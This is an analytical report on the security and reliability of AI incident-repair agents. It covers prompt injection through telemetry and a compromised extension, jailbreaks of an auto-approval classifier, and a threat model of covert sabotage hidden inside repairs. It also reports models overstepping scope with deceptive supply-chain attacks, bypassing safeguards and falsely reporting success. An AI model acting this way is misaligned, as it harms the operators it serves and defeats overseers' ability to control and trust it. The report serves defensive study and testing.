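Several attackers could also get past AIOpsShield. One might find a log field that the set-up missed. The researchers think this unlikely after a thorough set-up because the defender knows the system better than an outsider. But a new release of the order service can introduce new log messages, so the shop would have to repeat the set-up regularly. Some entries may also have too little structure for a template.

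Attackers can also mislead the agent without planting text in telemetry. The researchers acknowledge that someone can do this by editing the company's repair instructions or taking over one of the agent's tools. An outsider can also flood the shop with real requests. The metrics then correctly show an overload, so there is no false text to remove, and the agent may respond with a restart that makes the overload worse.

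### The Amazon Q Developer case

Attackers can reach an agent through its software, as a case from July 2025 shows. Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant available as an extension to the code editor Visual Studio Code. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the system that built the extension used a GitHub token with too many permissions. An attacker obtained the token and added malicious code to the extension's public source code, which was automatically included in the next release, version 1.84.0.

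JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025) explains that the malicious code called Amazon Q's command-line agent with a prompt to wipe the user's machine and cloud resources. AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025) reports that the targets included local files, cloud storage, virtual servers and user accounts. The prompt described the deletions as cleaning.

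The attack failed because the malicious code contained a syntax error. AWS says the code did not run and changed nothing in any customer's environment, so the case does not show whether the agent would have followed the prompt. AWS withdrew the release, replaced the token and published a clean version.

SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) gives 17 July as the release date and reports more than 964,000 installs of the extension. That figure covers all installs since launch, and presumably far fewer users received version 1.84.0.

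Telemetry sanitisation would not have helped, because the prompt came from software that the user had chosen to trust. In the shop, the equivalent would be a malicious update to the agent's log-search tool, which could also return false measurements with no suspicious text for a filter to find. In Podala Narasimha's threat model, a compromised tool server (A2) is a separate capability from planted content (A1), and this case supports the distinction.

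### Conflicting results for current models

The three log studies used models that are no longer the newest. Researchers have tested newer models more often as coding agents than as incident-response agents, and the results seem to conflict.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports the most favourable result. In auto mode, a classifier approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test it with 72 prompt-injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, each run ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Without auto mode or other added safeguards, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded in an average of 0.09% of attempts, so most of the resistance in this test came from the models.

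In the same test, attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 5.83% of the time with the automatic reviewer in OpenAI's Codex and 19.03% of the time with full access. The comparison may favour Anthropic's models in ways that are hard to judge. Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against an older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the test measured whether those attacks also worked on other models.

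Later in August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on Claude Code with Opus 5 in auto mode. It began with a request to summarise a web page and ended with the attacker's code running on the user's machine. He tried three variants five times each. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that they succeeded three, three and four times, or in 10 of 15 attempts. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* quotes Rehberger calling the results "representative for a motivated attack, but not comprehensive".

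Fifteen runs are too few for a precise rate, but enough to show that this attack often works. The finding does not contradict Anthropic's result of zero, because Rehberger's attack was not among the 72 scenarios. Crosley adds that the attack contained no malicious instructions, so a filter that looks for them had nothing to detect. In this respect, the attack resembles a false diagnosis. Each step the agent took looked reasonable, but the steps together caused harm.

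Anthropic told Rehberger, by his paraphrase, that auto mode is a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee. Anthropic also advises users to review high-stakes changes to production themselves. That advice is more useful to an operator than the test's result of zero, because the test's attackers wanted to steal data, commit fraud or obtain credentials, and none of those goals requires the agent to accept a false explanation for an outage.

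Another attack besides Rehberger's has worked against auto mode. The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes how text planted in a software library hijacked Claude Code and Codex while they were checking the library for security problems.

*Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) highlights Rehberger's observation that, in a few runs, Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command. Stopping a program is a normal way to contain an intrusion, so a safeguard against destructive actions may also prevent an incident-response agent from limiting the damage.

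### What changes when the attacker adapts

Fixed tests use attacks written in advance, whereas an adaptive attacker observes what fails and tries something else. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied adaptive attackers in a public competition with prize money. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models from late 2025, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

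Even the lowest of these rates is a problem if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 92% chance in 500. A program can send the shop 500 malformed orders in minutes. Real attempts are not independent, since an agent that rejects a text once will probably reject it again, but an adaptive attacker would change the text. In the competition, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts for every model, with no sign that participants were running out of attacks that worked.

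The competition was easier in some ways than attacking a production system. Participants could see the conversation that preceded their planted text, knew exactly which harmful action they had to cause, and could read the agent's reply. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Someone attacking the shop would see much less, though he could check from outside whether the vulnerable version had appeared. His failed attempts would also remain in the log, where an engineer might notice them.

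In other ways, the competition was harder than a real attack. Most scenarios required the agent to hide the harmful action in its final reply, but an attacker who plants a false diagnosis can let the agent report its repair openly. Participants also had only one turn, while an attacker who causes an outage can keep adding false evidence as the agent investigates.

An adaptive attacker would also look for gaps in AIOpsShield. Pasquini and colleagues reran their original attacks against it, using the same tool that helped them decide which fields to protect. They did not test an attacker who knew about the defence and searched for a field the tool had missed.

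## Covert sabotage by the agent during a repair

A covert saboteur already has a harmful aim when the incident begins, whereas an agent that believes planted evidence is still trying to repair the system. None of the incidents described so far is known to involve covert sabotage by an agent. The threat needs separate treatment because a saboteur would look for gaps in safeguards that engineers designed for accidents.

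### The threat model

The agent has a harmful aim, authority to change production, and a legitimate task that explains its actions. In the shop, such an agent would want billing's invoice run to fail, have permission to end database sessions, and be responding to a genuine alert about slow checkout.

Ending billing's sessions is a mistake or overreach if the agent has no harmful aim. An agent without the authority to end them can do harm only by giving bad advice. If the agent had no repair task, an engineer who saw it end those sessions would immediately ask why.

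An agent aims at harm, in this sense, if it chooses an action at least partly because of the harm. This does not require feelings or consciousness. Suppose the shop's agent could use another repair that was just as quick and did not affect billing. An agent aiming only to free connections would have no reason to prefer the harmful repair, but a saboteur would.

### Where a harmful aim could come from

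A model could acquire a harmful goal in training without anyone intending it. Developers reward behaviour that scores well, and different goals can produce the same scores. For example, a model might learn to value keeping its access, because agents with more access complete more tasks. In production, it might then use repairs to weaken the controls that limit it. This example is hypothetical, but every copy of such a model would have the same goal.

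Someone could also plant a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a particular trigger. One way is data poisoning, which means adding harmful examples to the training data. In October 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote that its work with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggested data poisoning may be easier than previously believed. The trigger could be one company's name, so the agent would behave well in everyone else's tests.

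The third possible source is an insider at the company or its supplier who can edit the agent's standing instructions. The insider could tell the agent to do harm and omit it from reports. Such an insider has more power than the support clerk in the Kubernetes threat model, who can only make requests. Hidden instructions resemble prompt injection, but they arrive through a channel the agent is supposed to obey, so they bypass any filter on telemetry.

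| Origin | Who intends the harm | Where the aim is stored | What should remove the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal acquired in training | No human | The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts | Using a different model |
| Backdoor | Whoever planted it | The model's weights | Removing the trigger or using a different model |
| Hidden instructions | The insider | The agent's configuration or memory | Deleting the instructions |

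Hidden instructions are the easiest of these to investigate because a reviewer can find and read the text, whereas nobody can read a goal or a backdoor directly from a model's weights.

### Why repair work provides cover

People expect disruptive actions during an incident. If the shop's agent restarted 12 pods and ended 30 database sessions on a quiet afternoon, someone would ask why, but during an outage the same actions look like an attempt to fix it.

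Time is short, so an engineer may approve a command after reading only its text. New damage is also hard to distinguish from old because the system is already failing. If billing stops while checkout is slow, the engineers will probably assume both problems have the same cause.

Repairs often fail even when the agent isn't sabotaging them. Fu and colleagues report that the best combination of model and settings in Incident-Arena passed the benchmark's checks in 64.3% of its runs. In R2Act, even the strongest models often proposed an invalid repair after a correct diagnosis. A saboteur whose repair fails therefore behaves much like an ordinary agent.

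A repair provides only limited cover for sabotage, because a serious outage usually leads to a review, and engineers may examine the agent's commands more closely than they would after routine maintenance. But reviewers tend to concentrate on what started the outage, and if the agent writes the incident summary, it can influence where they look.

The harm could take several general forms:

- An incomplete repair clears the alert but leaves the fault in place.
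- A weakened safeguard makes a later intrusion or accident more likely.
- A misleading diagnosis causes a human to make the harmful change, so the agent's own record looks clean.
- Delayed damage appears only after the incident has closed, when fewer people connect it with the repair.

Each of these changes can also be an honest mistake. For example, the enlarged connection pool that later stopped billing's invoice run would look the same whether the agent overlooked billing or knew the change would leave it short of connections.

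### What one unauthorised change proves

How strongly an out-of-scope change suggests sabotage depends on how often honest agents make such changes. In Incident-Arena, agents changed something outside the task's permitted list in 448 of 3,000 runs (14.9%).

Assume that all 448 changes were honest errors or overreach. Assume also that the agent is a saboteur in 1 run out of 10,000, and that a saboteur always makes an off-list change. Nobody has measured the true rate of sabotage, so the 1 in 10,000 is only for illustration. With S for sabotage and C for an off-list change, Bayes' rule gives

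P(S | C) = P(C | S) P(S) / [P(C | S) P(S) + P(C | not S) P(not S)]

= (1 × 0.0001) / (1 × 0.0001 + 0.149 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.00067

An off-list change raises the probability of sabotage from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 1,500. Out of 10,000 runs, one would involve a saboteur, while about 1,490 honest runs would also contain an off-list change. An investigator who accused the agent after every such change would almost always be wrong.

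The table shows how other evidence would change the result. The third row uses a rate from Wang and colleagues' simulations, in which Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in 57% of harmful sessions. This row combines rates from different experiments, so it is only a rough guide.

| Evidence | Share of saboteur runs with it | Share of honest runs with it | Resulting probability of sabotage |
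|---|---|---|---|
| An off-list change | 100% | 14.9% | 1 in 1,500 |
| An off-list change, if saboteurs usually avoid them | 10% | 14.9% | 1 in 15,000 |
| An off-list change and a false or incomplete report | 100% | 8.5% | 1 in 850 |
| Something honest agents do once in 10,000 runs | 100% | 0.01% | 1 in 2 |

In the second row, the off-list change slightly lowers the estimated probability of sabotage. This could be the realistic case, since a careful saboteur has good reason to do its damage with permitted actions. If so, an agent's record of using only permitted actions is poor evidence that it is not a saboteur.

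The 14.9% figure may also be too low. Fu and colleagues assign each failed run to the first category that fits, and they check for off-list changes after checking whether the agent declared the repair finished. Some unfinished runs could therefore contain off-list changes that the 448 does not include.

### What would be stronger evidence

Several off-list changes are rarely independent evidence of sabotage, because a model will often repeat an honest mistake in the same situation, as Wang and colleagues found. If the changes were independent, five would be enough to raise the probability of sabotage above one half.

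Evidence that the harm depends on something irrelevant to the repair would be more informative. The investigators could run the agent in two copies of the shop with the same fault, documentation and permissions, and switch off the audit log in only one. If the agent stopped the invoice run only when the log was off, neither ignorance of billing nor the difficulty of the repair would explain the difference. A backdoor would produce a similar pattern, with harm only when the trigger was present, but the investigators would need some idea of what the trigger was to test for this.

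Testers could also give the agent a harmless repair that is clearly documented and as quick as the harmful one. An overreaching agent should usually take it. If the agent kept choosing the harmful repair, or found another way to stop the invoice run after a safeguard blocked the first, its behavior would be hard to explain as overreach.

False reports are stronger evidence of sabotage when they are selective. An agent that reports everything poorly may just be bad at summarizing, but one that accurately lists 40 commands and repeatedly omits the same harmful one is more suspicious. Even then, it might be hiding a mistake rather than sabotage.

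Investigators can often read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. A stated plan to do harm would be important evidence, but its absence would not clear the agent. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI writes that its results underscore the need for auditing techniques that go beyond examining the chain of thought.

Investigators can rerun a suspected model hundreds of times, which they can't do with a human suspect. They have to preserve its exact version, instructions and memory, because an update to any of these could remove the cause of the sabotage. However, the model may recognise the rerun as a test. If they confirm sabotage that comes from the weights, they have to suspect every other agent that uses the same model, even those that have never done anything wrong.

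### Anthropic's sabotage risk reports

Anthropic has published formal assessments of whether its own models might commit sabotage. In its pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) distinguished sabotage from misalignment in general, which includes faults such as flattering users or writing code just to pass the tests. It also distinguished sabotage from loss of control, which it considered a narrower set of catastrophes and expected to happen through sabotage.

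The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 links to a report on sabotage risk that Anthropic published on 10 February 2026. Anthropic defines sabotage risk as the risk that the model's autonomous actions will contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes, and concludes that it is "very low but not negligible".

This conclusion covers only catastrophes, but an operator would also want to know about lesser harms, such as a failed invoice run that is serious for one shop. Both reports also exclude threats in which intentional harm by humans plays a central role, which appears to rule out hidden instructions from an insider and most backdoors. The reports are therefore mainly relevant to sabotage driven by goals the agent acquired in training.

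Later assessments are similar but slightly less reassuring. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, quotes Anthropic's rating of alignment risk as "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview". He argues that the absence of a disaster so far is only modest evidence against rising risk, because model capabilities are improving faster than alignment techniques. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported no new concerning alignment properties. It compared Opus 5 with Claude Fable 5, a more capable model that Anthropic had rated as very low risk. That comparison is reasonable but depends on the earlier rating being right.

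Anthropic wrote in its post on auto mode that it did not see misaligned models in practice. This is useful evidence, because the company logs its agents' misbehaviour and would probably notice a frequent problem. It is weaker evidence about rare sabotage, because the log's examples, such as an attempted migration of a production database, are cases that somebody noticed and could explain as overeager behaviour.

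### AISI's simulated supply-chain attacks

In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues at AISI (2026) tested OpenAI models for unauthorised action in simulated security challenges. A supply-chain attack corrupts software that its target uses. The models had to break into one listed machine and retrieve a hidden text. The instructions named the networks in scope, which did not include the public internet, although the models appeared to have access to it.

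The researchers generated 100 scenarios and ran each five times, with a limit of 200 turns. Most scenarios began with a summary of many failed attempts, so the model started in the middle of a long and frustrating job. Other language models simulated every tool result, so the attacks could not reach real targets. AISI switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such activity.

In the most serious runs, Astra found a public software project that the target seemed to use, created a false identity, and offered the project's maintainer malicious code with a misleading explanation. Sometimes it made harmless contributions first. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), 29.2% of Astra's runs ended in a complete attack, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which Souly and colleagues tested on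 fewer scenarios. They note that some runs ended while the model was still trying to create an account, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

These attacks were deliberate and deceptive, but they are better evidence of overreach than of sabotage. Astra was using them to complete its assigned task. It also asked the operator for permission in 82% of runs in the ten scenarios that had produced the most attacks in early testing, and a saboteur would have little reason to reveal its plan. The maintainer would have received malicious code in either case.

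Every time Astra asked a question, the test program replied automatically, "Please proceed to the next step using your best judgement." Astra treated this as permission in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting that the message was probably automated. The same could happen during incident response. If the shop's agent asked at 3 AM whether it could restart billing, the program that runs it could send a similar generic reply, and the agent could treat that as approval.

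Adding one sentence stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope reduced complete attacks in the ten scenarios from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. The four remaining attacks show that the sentence was not a reliable safeguard. The drop also fits overreach better than sabotage, because a model trying to harm the maintainer would have less reason to stop when the rule became clearer.

Astra often discussed whether its surroundings were real, and sometimes justified an attack by saying it might be in a simulation. The researchers think this may have contributed to the result. But Astra also attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real, and some of its evidence for a simulation was wrong. For instance, it claimed that a 64-character code had only 63 characters and so must be fake. The stated reason may have been an excuse, so investigators cannot simply accept the chain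 of thought as an explanation.

A model's instructions can also misdescribe its environment. In an assessment of four real intrusions by Claude during security tests, Anthropic writes that Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, although the systems were connected to the internet. A model in that situation can enter a real company's systems without intending to harm the company.

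### Why OpenAI's tests ranked the same models differently

OpenAI built its own test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its scope. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time without production safeguards, while Astra never did. AISI found the opposite order. OpenAI counted any move beyond the target, whereas AISI's figures cover only complete attacks, so OpenAI's broader definition makes its zero for Astra even harder to reconcile with AISI's 29.2%.

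The most likely explanation is that the scenarios differed in ways that affected what the models did. AISI designed its scenarios to elicit this behaviour, so its rates do not estimate how often Astra attacks anyone in ordinary use. A single percentage therefore cannot describe how inclined a model is to exceed its scope.

OpenAI also simulated 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks. Its system card for Astra reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software-security company Socket, gives the counts as 34 for Astra and 73 for Sol. Astra's rate was about 1 flag per 1,600 tasks.

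Some of the flagged actions would be serious in an incident. Astra changed a deployment script to get around a production safeguard, and it created users directly in a database, bypassing an application's access controls. In another task, it scheduled an automation after enabling every available action and turning off approval for each one. A saboteur might weaken controls this way, but each action could also be a shortcut past an obstacle.

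The less often honest agents produce serious flags, the more a flag raises the probability of sabotage. If honest agents produce one in only 1 task out of 1,600 and saboteurs always produce one, a flag raises the assumed probability of sabotage from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 7. If the prior is 1 in a million, the flag raises it to about 1 in 630. An investigator therefore needs to know how often honest agents are flagged on similar work, and the answer will still depend heavily on a prior that nobody knows.

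### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it fell short on "staying within scope and authorisation" and on how it described its work to the user.

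Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model could continue a task without asking permission and use outside tools even when this was unsafe. It had also become better at avoiding what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before the task is complete. Jain said it is hard to keep an agent within its scope while letting it push through obstacles. An incident-response agent needs to do both, because it will repair very little if it gives up at the first permission error.

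The reported faults do not show that GPT-6.1 Astra had a harmful aim. A model that has learned to put finishing a task above almost everything else may exceed its scope and then describe the work as cleaner than it was. But sabotage by such a model would be harder to identify, because unauthorised changes and false reports would also be common in runs without sabotage.

Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI planned to look for the root cause of the deceptive behaviour, keep the same base model for later versions, and use training that rewards correct behaviour. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, from the Turkish public broadcaster, later reported that OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. The release alone does not show whether OpenAI found the cause.

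### Ability and inclination

Researchers sometimes test sabotage by telling a model to commit it. They might ask an agent to repair the shop while secretly causing billing to fail, then measure how often it succeeds undetected. Critics object that this measures ability rather than inclination. The model may simply be obeying the instruction or treating the exercise as a game, so its success is weak evidence of what it would do unasked.

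The objection is correct about goals acquired in training, but the tests are still useful. In simple terms,

P(successful sabotage) = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt)

Tests that instruct a model to sabotage a repair estimate how often it can succeed. The model's inclination to sabotage matters less if it nearly always fails when it tries. If it nearly always succeeds, the operator's safety depends on that inclination, which is much harder to measure. These tests can underestimate the model's ability, because it may refuse or make only a half-hearted attempt when told to do harm.

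The objection is much weaker for hidden instructions from an insider. The insider also tells the model to commit sabotage, so a test with similar instructions measures the threat fairly directly, including how often the model refuses. The test can also cover part of the threat from a backdoor by measuring how much damage the agent could do once the trigger appeared.

Tests without such instructions are necessary to measure inclination, but they need many runs. If the true rate of sabotage were 1 in 10,000, there would be a 74% chance of finding no saboteur at all in 3,000 runs, the size of Incident-Arena's experiment. To rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence, testers would need n clean runs such that

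(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

which gives n ≈ 30,000. They would also need a verifier that detected every act of sabotage, including delayed damage and misleading advice.

Even then, the result would apply only to situations like those in the test. The ranking of Astra and Sol reversed when the scenario changed, and a model with a harmful aim might behave well whenever it recognised a test. Without the trigger, 30,000 clean runs would provide almost no evidence against a backdoor. An operator worried about backdoors would learn more by finding out who trained the model, what data they used, and who could have altered it since.

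## How a sandbox test measures side effects

A clean test result means only that the verifier detected no harm, so its value depends on what the verifier checks. To test an agent before letting it repair production, the example shop's engineers would have to build a copy of the shop that breaks realistically, then decide how to recognise a good repair.

### Building the test

The engineers start a complete copy of the shop on a temporary cluster, with the 12 order pods, billing, the shared database and a program that imitates customers. Every run needs an identical copy, because differences between copies could be mistaken for differences between agents. Fu and colleagues create a new cluster for each run of Incident-Arena and keep all software versions the same. Their largest application, a chat service modelled on Slack, has 35 pods, plus 12 for monitoring, the load generator and other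 test equipment.

Next, the engineers run the healthy copy under normal load and record its response times, failed requests and queue lengths, and whether its data is correct. These measurements become the limits that a repaired system must meet. Fu and colleagues take them once per application before testing any agent, so they cannot adjust the limits to suit the results. The shop should also record how long billing's invoice run takes and how many invoices it produces.

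The engineers then inject the fault, here the release of the order service that holds database connections too long. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 90 problems on live Kubernetes systems, advises testers to inject a defect and let it cause the symptoms. If a tool instead creates the symptoms directly, for example by dropping network packets, the only real remedy is to switch off the tool. *SREGym* reports that in two earlier benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench, the fault injectors run as pods that an agent can find and disable.

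Simulated customers keep placing orders while the agent works. The load should include services that the fault does not affect, because the repair may disrupt them. In the shop, the test should run the nightly invoice job soon after the agent finishes, even if the test is in the afternoon.

The agent should have the same tools and credentials it would have in production, but no access to the verifier. Some benchmarks grant broader permissions. For example, *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives every agent full administrator rights and allows no human intervention, so we can infer little from its results about a product such as AWS DevOps Agent, which needs approval for each change.

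In Incident-Arena, the agent has an hour to make the repair but may declare it finished sooner. The test stops the agent's process before grading begins, because an agent could keep the shop working by repeatedly stepping in, such as ending stuck database sessions every minute, and the shop would slow down again once the agent stopped. Grading lasts three minutes under fresh traffic and starts at the beginning of a load cycle, so no agent benefits from being graded during a lull in traffic.

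### Checking the verifier with scripted runs

Before testing an agent, the engineers should confirm that a script that performs a known correct repair passes the test and that a script that does nothing fails it.

Fu and colleagues checked all 20 tasks with two scripts, one that applies the correct repair and one that does nothing. On every task, the repair passed and doing nothing failed. If the correct repair fails, either the verifier is rejecting good work or the fault is impossible to fix, so an agent's failure on that task is not evidence about the agent. If doing nothing passes, either the fault disappears by itself or the verifier cannot detect it, so an agent could pass without fixing anything.

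These two scripts do not show that the verifier can detect side effects, because a verifier that measures only checkout speed would also pass the rollback and fail the run that does nothing. The shop needs a third script that repairs checkout but damages billing, and the verifier must fail it. The scripted reckless agent in Wang and colleagues' replications served a similar purpose. A thorough tester would write such a script for each class of side effect that matters to the company.

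The correct repair also provides a practical estimate of M, the state that a minimal correct repair would leave. The verifier can compare settings in the two runs directly. The simulated customers may buy different things in each run, so the verifier can't compare orders one by one, but it can check rules such as "every paid order has one invoice".

### What a recovery check misses

Many benchmarks mainly test whether service returned. According to Fu and colleagues, a repair passes in AIOpsLab if every service is up afterwards, and in ITBench if the alert clears. Clark and colleagues set a stricter standard in SREGym, where the injected fault must be gone and the system must be healthy, as judged by users' requests and the state of the programs and the cluster.

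Suppose the shop's agent raises the order service's connection pools from 20 to 25, then rolls back the faulty release without restoring the pools. Every service is up, the alert has cleared and the fault is gone. The repair would pass AIOpsLab and ITBench, and probably SREGym. But on a busy evening, the larger pools can still leave too few connections for billing's invoice run.

A repair can pass a recovery check without fixing the defect. Clark and colleagues report that a program that only restarts pods repeatedly can "solve" 8 of 18 ITBench repair problems, because the restarts clear the alert while the defect remains.

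SREGym's results also show that agents can restore service without understanding the fault. Repairs succeeded 40.4% to 78.5% of the time, depending on the agent, the model and whether the testers added unrelated disturbances. The success rate was 68% to 89% when the initial diagnosis was correct and 22% to 62% when it was wrong. After a wrong diagnosis, some agents succeeded because they later found the real cause, while others recognised a symptom and applied a remedy that happened to work.

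Agents also tend to make more repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis. Without added disturbances, Stratus, a specialised agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 3.82 attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.88 after a correct one. Stratus can undo a failed attempt before trying again. An agent without this feature could leave several unnecessary changes behind, and a verifier that checks only for recovery would not count them.

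### Incident-Arena's two gates

Incident-Arena tests recovery and safety separately. Its outcome gate measures response times, errors and successfully handled requests after the agent has finished. Its safety gate restarts the affected service, or triggers the fault again, and checks that the repair is still in place. It also checks that protected data and safeguards are intact and that the agent changed only what the task permitted. A run must pass both gates. Both gates use ordinary code, so the result does not depend on a language model's judgement.

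In the shop, the outcome gate would pass the agent that did not restore the pools. The safety gate would fail it if the test writer had excluded pool sizes from the permitted changes or set a maximum of 23. A test writer who had not thought of billing might do neither, and the safety gate would then miss the problem.

Fu and colleagues also tested whether an agent could pass by falsely reporting success. In a modified task, an outside process reintroduced a database fault about once a second, so no repair could last. The agent reported success in 11 of 17 runs, and the outcome checks failed all 11. In each case, the agent had some evidence for its claim, because a test write had succeeded before the fault returned, but it had stopped checking too soon.

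### Results of 3,000 runs

Fu and colleagues tested ten models, each with an agent program, at every available reasoning setting. Each combination attempted all 20 tasks three times, for a total of 3,000 runs. The best combination passed 64.3% of its runs. The table shows why runs failed. Its counts overlap because a run could fail for several reasons.

| Problem | Failed runs |
|---|---|
| The agent never declared the repair finished | 317 |
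| It changed something outside the permitted list | 448 |
| It left the injected fault, or damage from the fault, in place | 809 |
| The repair did not last through a restart or the next trigger | 782 |
| It declared the repair finished while the service was still outside its limits | 756 |

Fu and colleagues recorded which setting the agent had changed in 439 of the 448 runs with off-list changes. In most of these runs (261), the agent changed a setting in a different subsystem from the fault. In 70, it changed a neighbouring setting in the right subsystem, and in 57 it chose the right setting but moved it too far. The other 51 involved protected database settings.

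Agents carried out every step of the reference repair in 1,638 of the 2,967 runs whose action records were complete enough to analyse, but only 966 of those 1,638 runs (59%) passed. Of the 672 failures, 340 failed only the outcome gate. In some of these, a queue was still draining or a restart was unfinished. More often, the agent had not cleared up damage left by the fault, such as duplicate records.

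Another 329 of the runs with the full repair failed a safety check. In 145 of them, the agent moved a maintenance job to another unsafe time. In 38, it fixed a connection pool and then raised its size above the permitted maximum, much like the mistake in the shop.

Agents that made no further changes after the full repair passed 69.6% of the time, compared with 53.0% for agents that made more changes. Agents that declared success within two minutes of the last correct step passed in 71.7% of runs, compared with 18.6% for those that took ten minutes or more. Fu and colleagues conclude that agents should check the system under load and leave a working repair alone. The advice is sensible, but these comparisons do not prove that the extra activity caused the failures, since an agent may keep working because it can see that something is still wrong. The gap between quick and slow declarations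 persists within most tasks, so differences in task difficulty do not fully explain it.

Partial repairs rarely passed in the 12 tasks that had more than one fault. Agents carried out part of the reference repair in 595 runs. They declared the repair complete in 549 of those runs but passed in only 15.

More reasoning made little difference to the pass rate. Across the eight models with five reasoning settings, the pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, while the average cost per run rose from $1.46 to $3.38. The 95% confidence interval for the change in pass rate is −4.8 to +13.8 percentage points, so the true effect could be zero. One exception was Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, which rose from 23% to 42% between its lowest and highest settings.

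### Totals that disagree

The paper reports its best pass rate inconsistently, as 64.3% in the abstract, 65% in the conclusion and 60.0% in a chart of individual tasks. The last two figures are both for GPT-6 Astra at its second-highest reasoning setting. Each combination of model and setting had 60 runs, so 38 passes would be 63.3% and 39 would be 65%. A rate of 64.3% is possible only if Fu and colleagues left out some runs or averaged the results differently.

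The text gives 1,948 failures, but the results for each model add up to 1,139 passes, which leaves 1,861 failures. The difference of 87 runs is too small to change the main patterns. The breakdown by model also suggests that the 448 runs with off-list changes include about 21 that never finished, which makes the 14.9% used in the sabotage calculation less likely to be an undercount.

A conflict in the paper's results for the two gates matters more for measuring side effects. The table of gate results lists 990 runs that passed one gate and failed the other, and 246 with the opposite result. If the columns follow the order in the table's title, with outcome first, 990 runs restored service but failed the safety gate. Only 246 runs in the whole experiment would then have failed just the outcome gate, but there were 340 such failures among runs with the full repair. Reversing the columns removes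 this contradiction.

| Order of the columns | Runs that restored service | Of these, runs that failed the safety gate |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome, then safety | 2,129 | 990 (47%) |
| Safety, then outcome | 1,385 | 246 (18%) |

A recovery-only check would have passed all the runs in the middle column. About a fifth to a half of those passes would have been wrong by Incident-Arena's standard, although in some of them the repair did not last but had no effect on other services.

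The samples are also too small to rank the leading models. GPT-6 Astra passed 59.0% of runs across all its reasoning settings (95% interval: 43.0% to 74.3%). Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54.0% (38.7% to 69.0%). The intervals are wide because there are only 20 tasks, and 13 of them use the same chat application.

### Safe repairs by human administrators

Comparing agents with humans helps show whether a low pass rate reflects poor agents or an unreasonable test. *DBA-Bench* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave eight automated systems and human database administrators 106 problems on live databases with active workloads. An attempt counted as a safe pass if it produced a measurable recovery or removed the fault, without breaking a safety constraint.

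The humans achieved a safe pass rate of 93.4% (99 of 106 problems), while the best automated system achieved 17.9% (19 problems). Because the humans found safe repairs in nearly every case, an unreasonable verifier cannot explain most of the gap. Two of the automated systems were specialised database agents running on GPT-5.5. The experiment dates from July 2026, and newer models may do better.

Of all 848 automated runs, 19.6% achieved the required outcome and 12.4% were safe passes. If every safe pass also achieved the required outcome, about 37% of the runs that achieved it broke a safety constraint. This share falls between the two possible figures for Incident-Arena, but the benchmarks define safety differently, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

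### Durability, cleanup and risky commands

InfraBench tests agents on 12 infrastructure tasks, such as recovering a database or removing a dead server from a cluster. Gao and colleagues ran 18 combinations of model and agent program three times on each task. They classified the verifier's checks by whether they tested that the system worked, that the repair survived events such as a restart, or that the agent had cleaned up.

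| Type of check | Passed | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Function | 1,276 of 1,395 | 91.5% |
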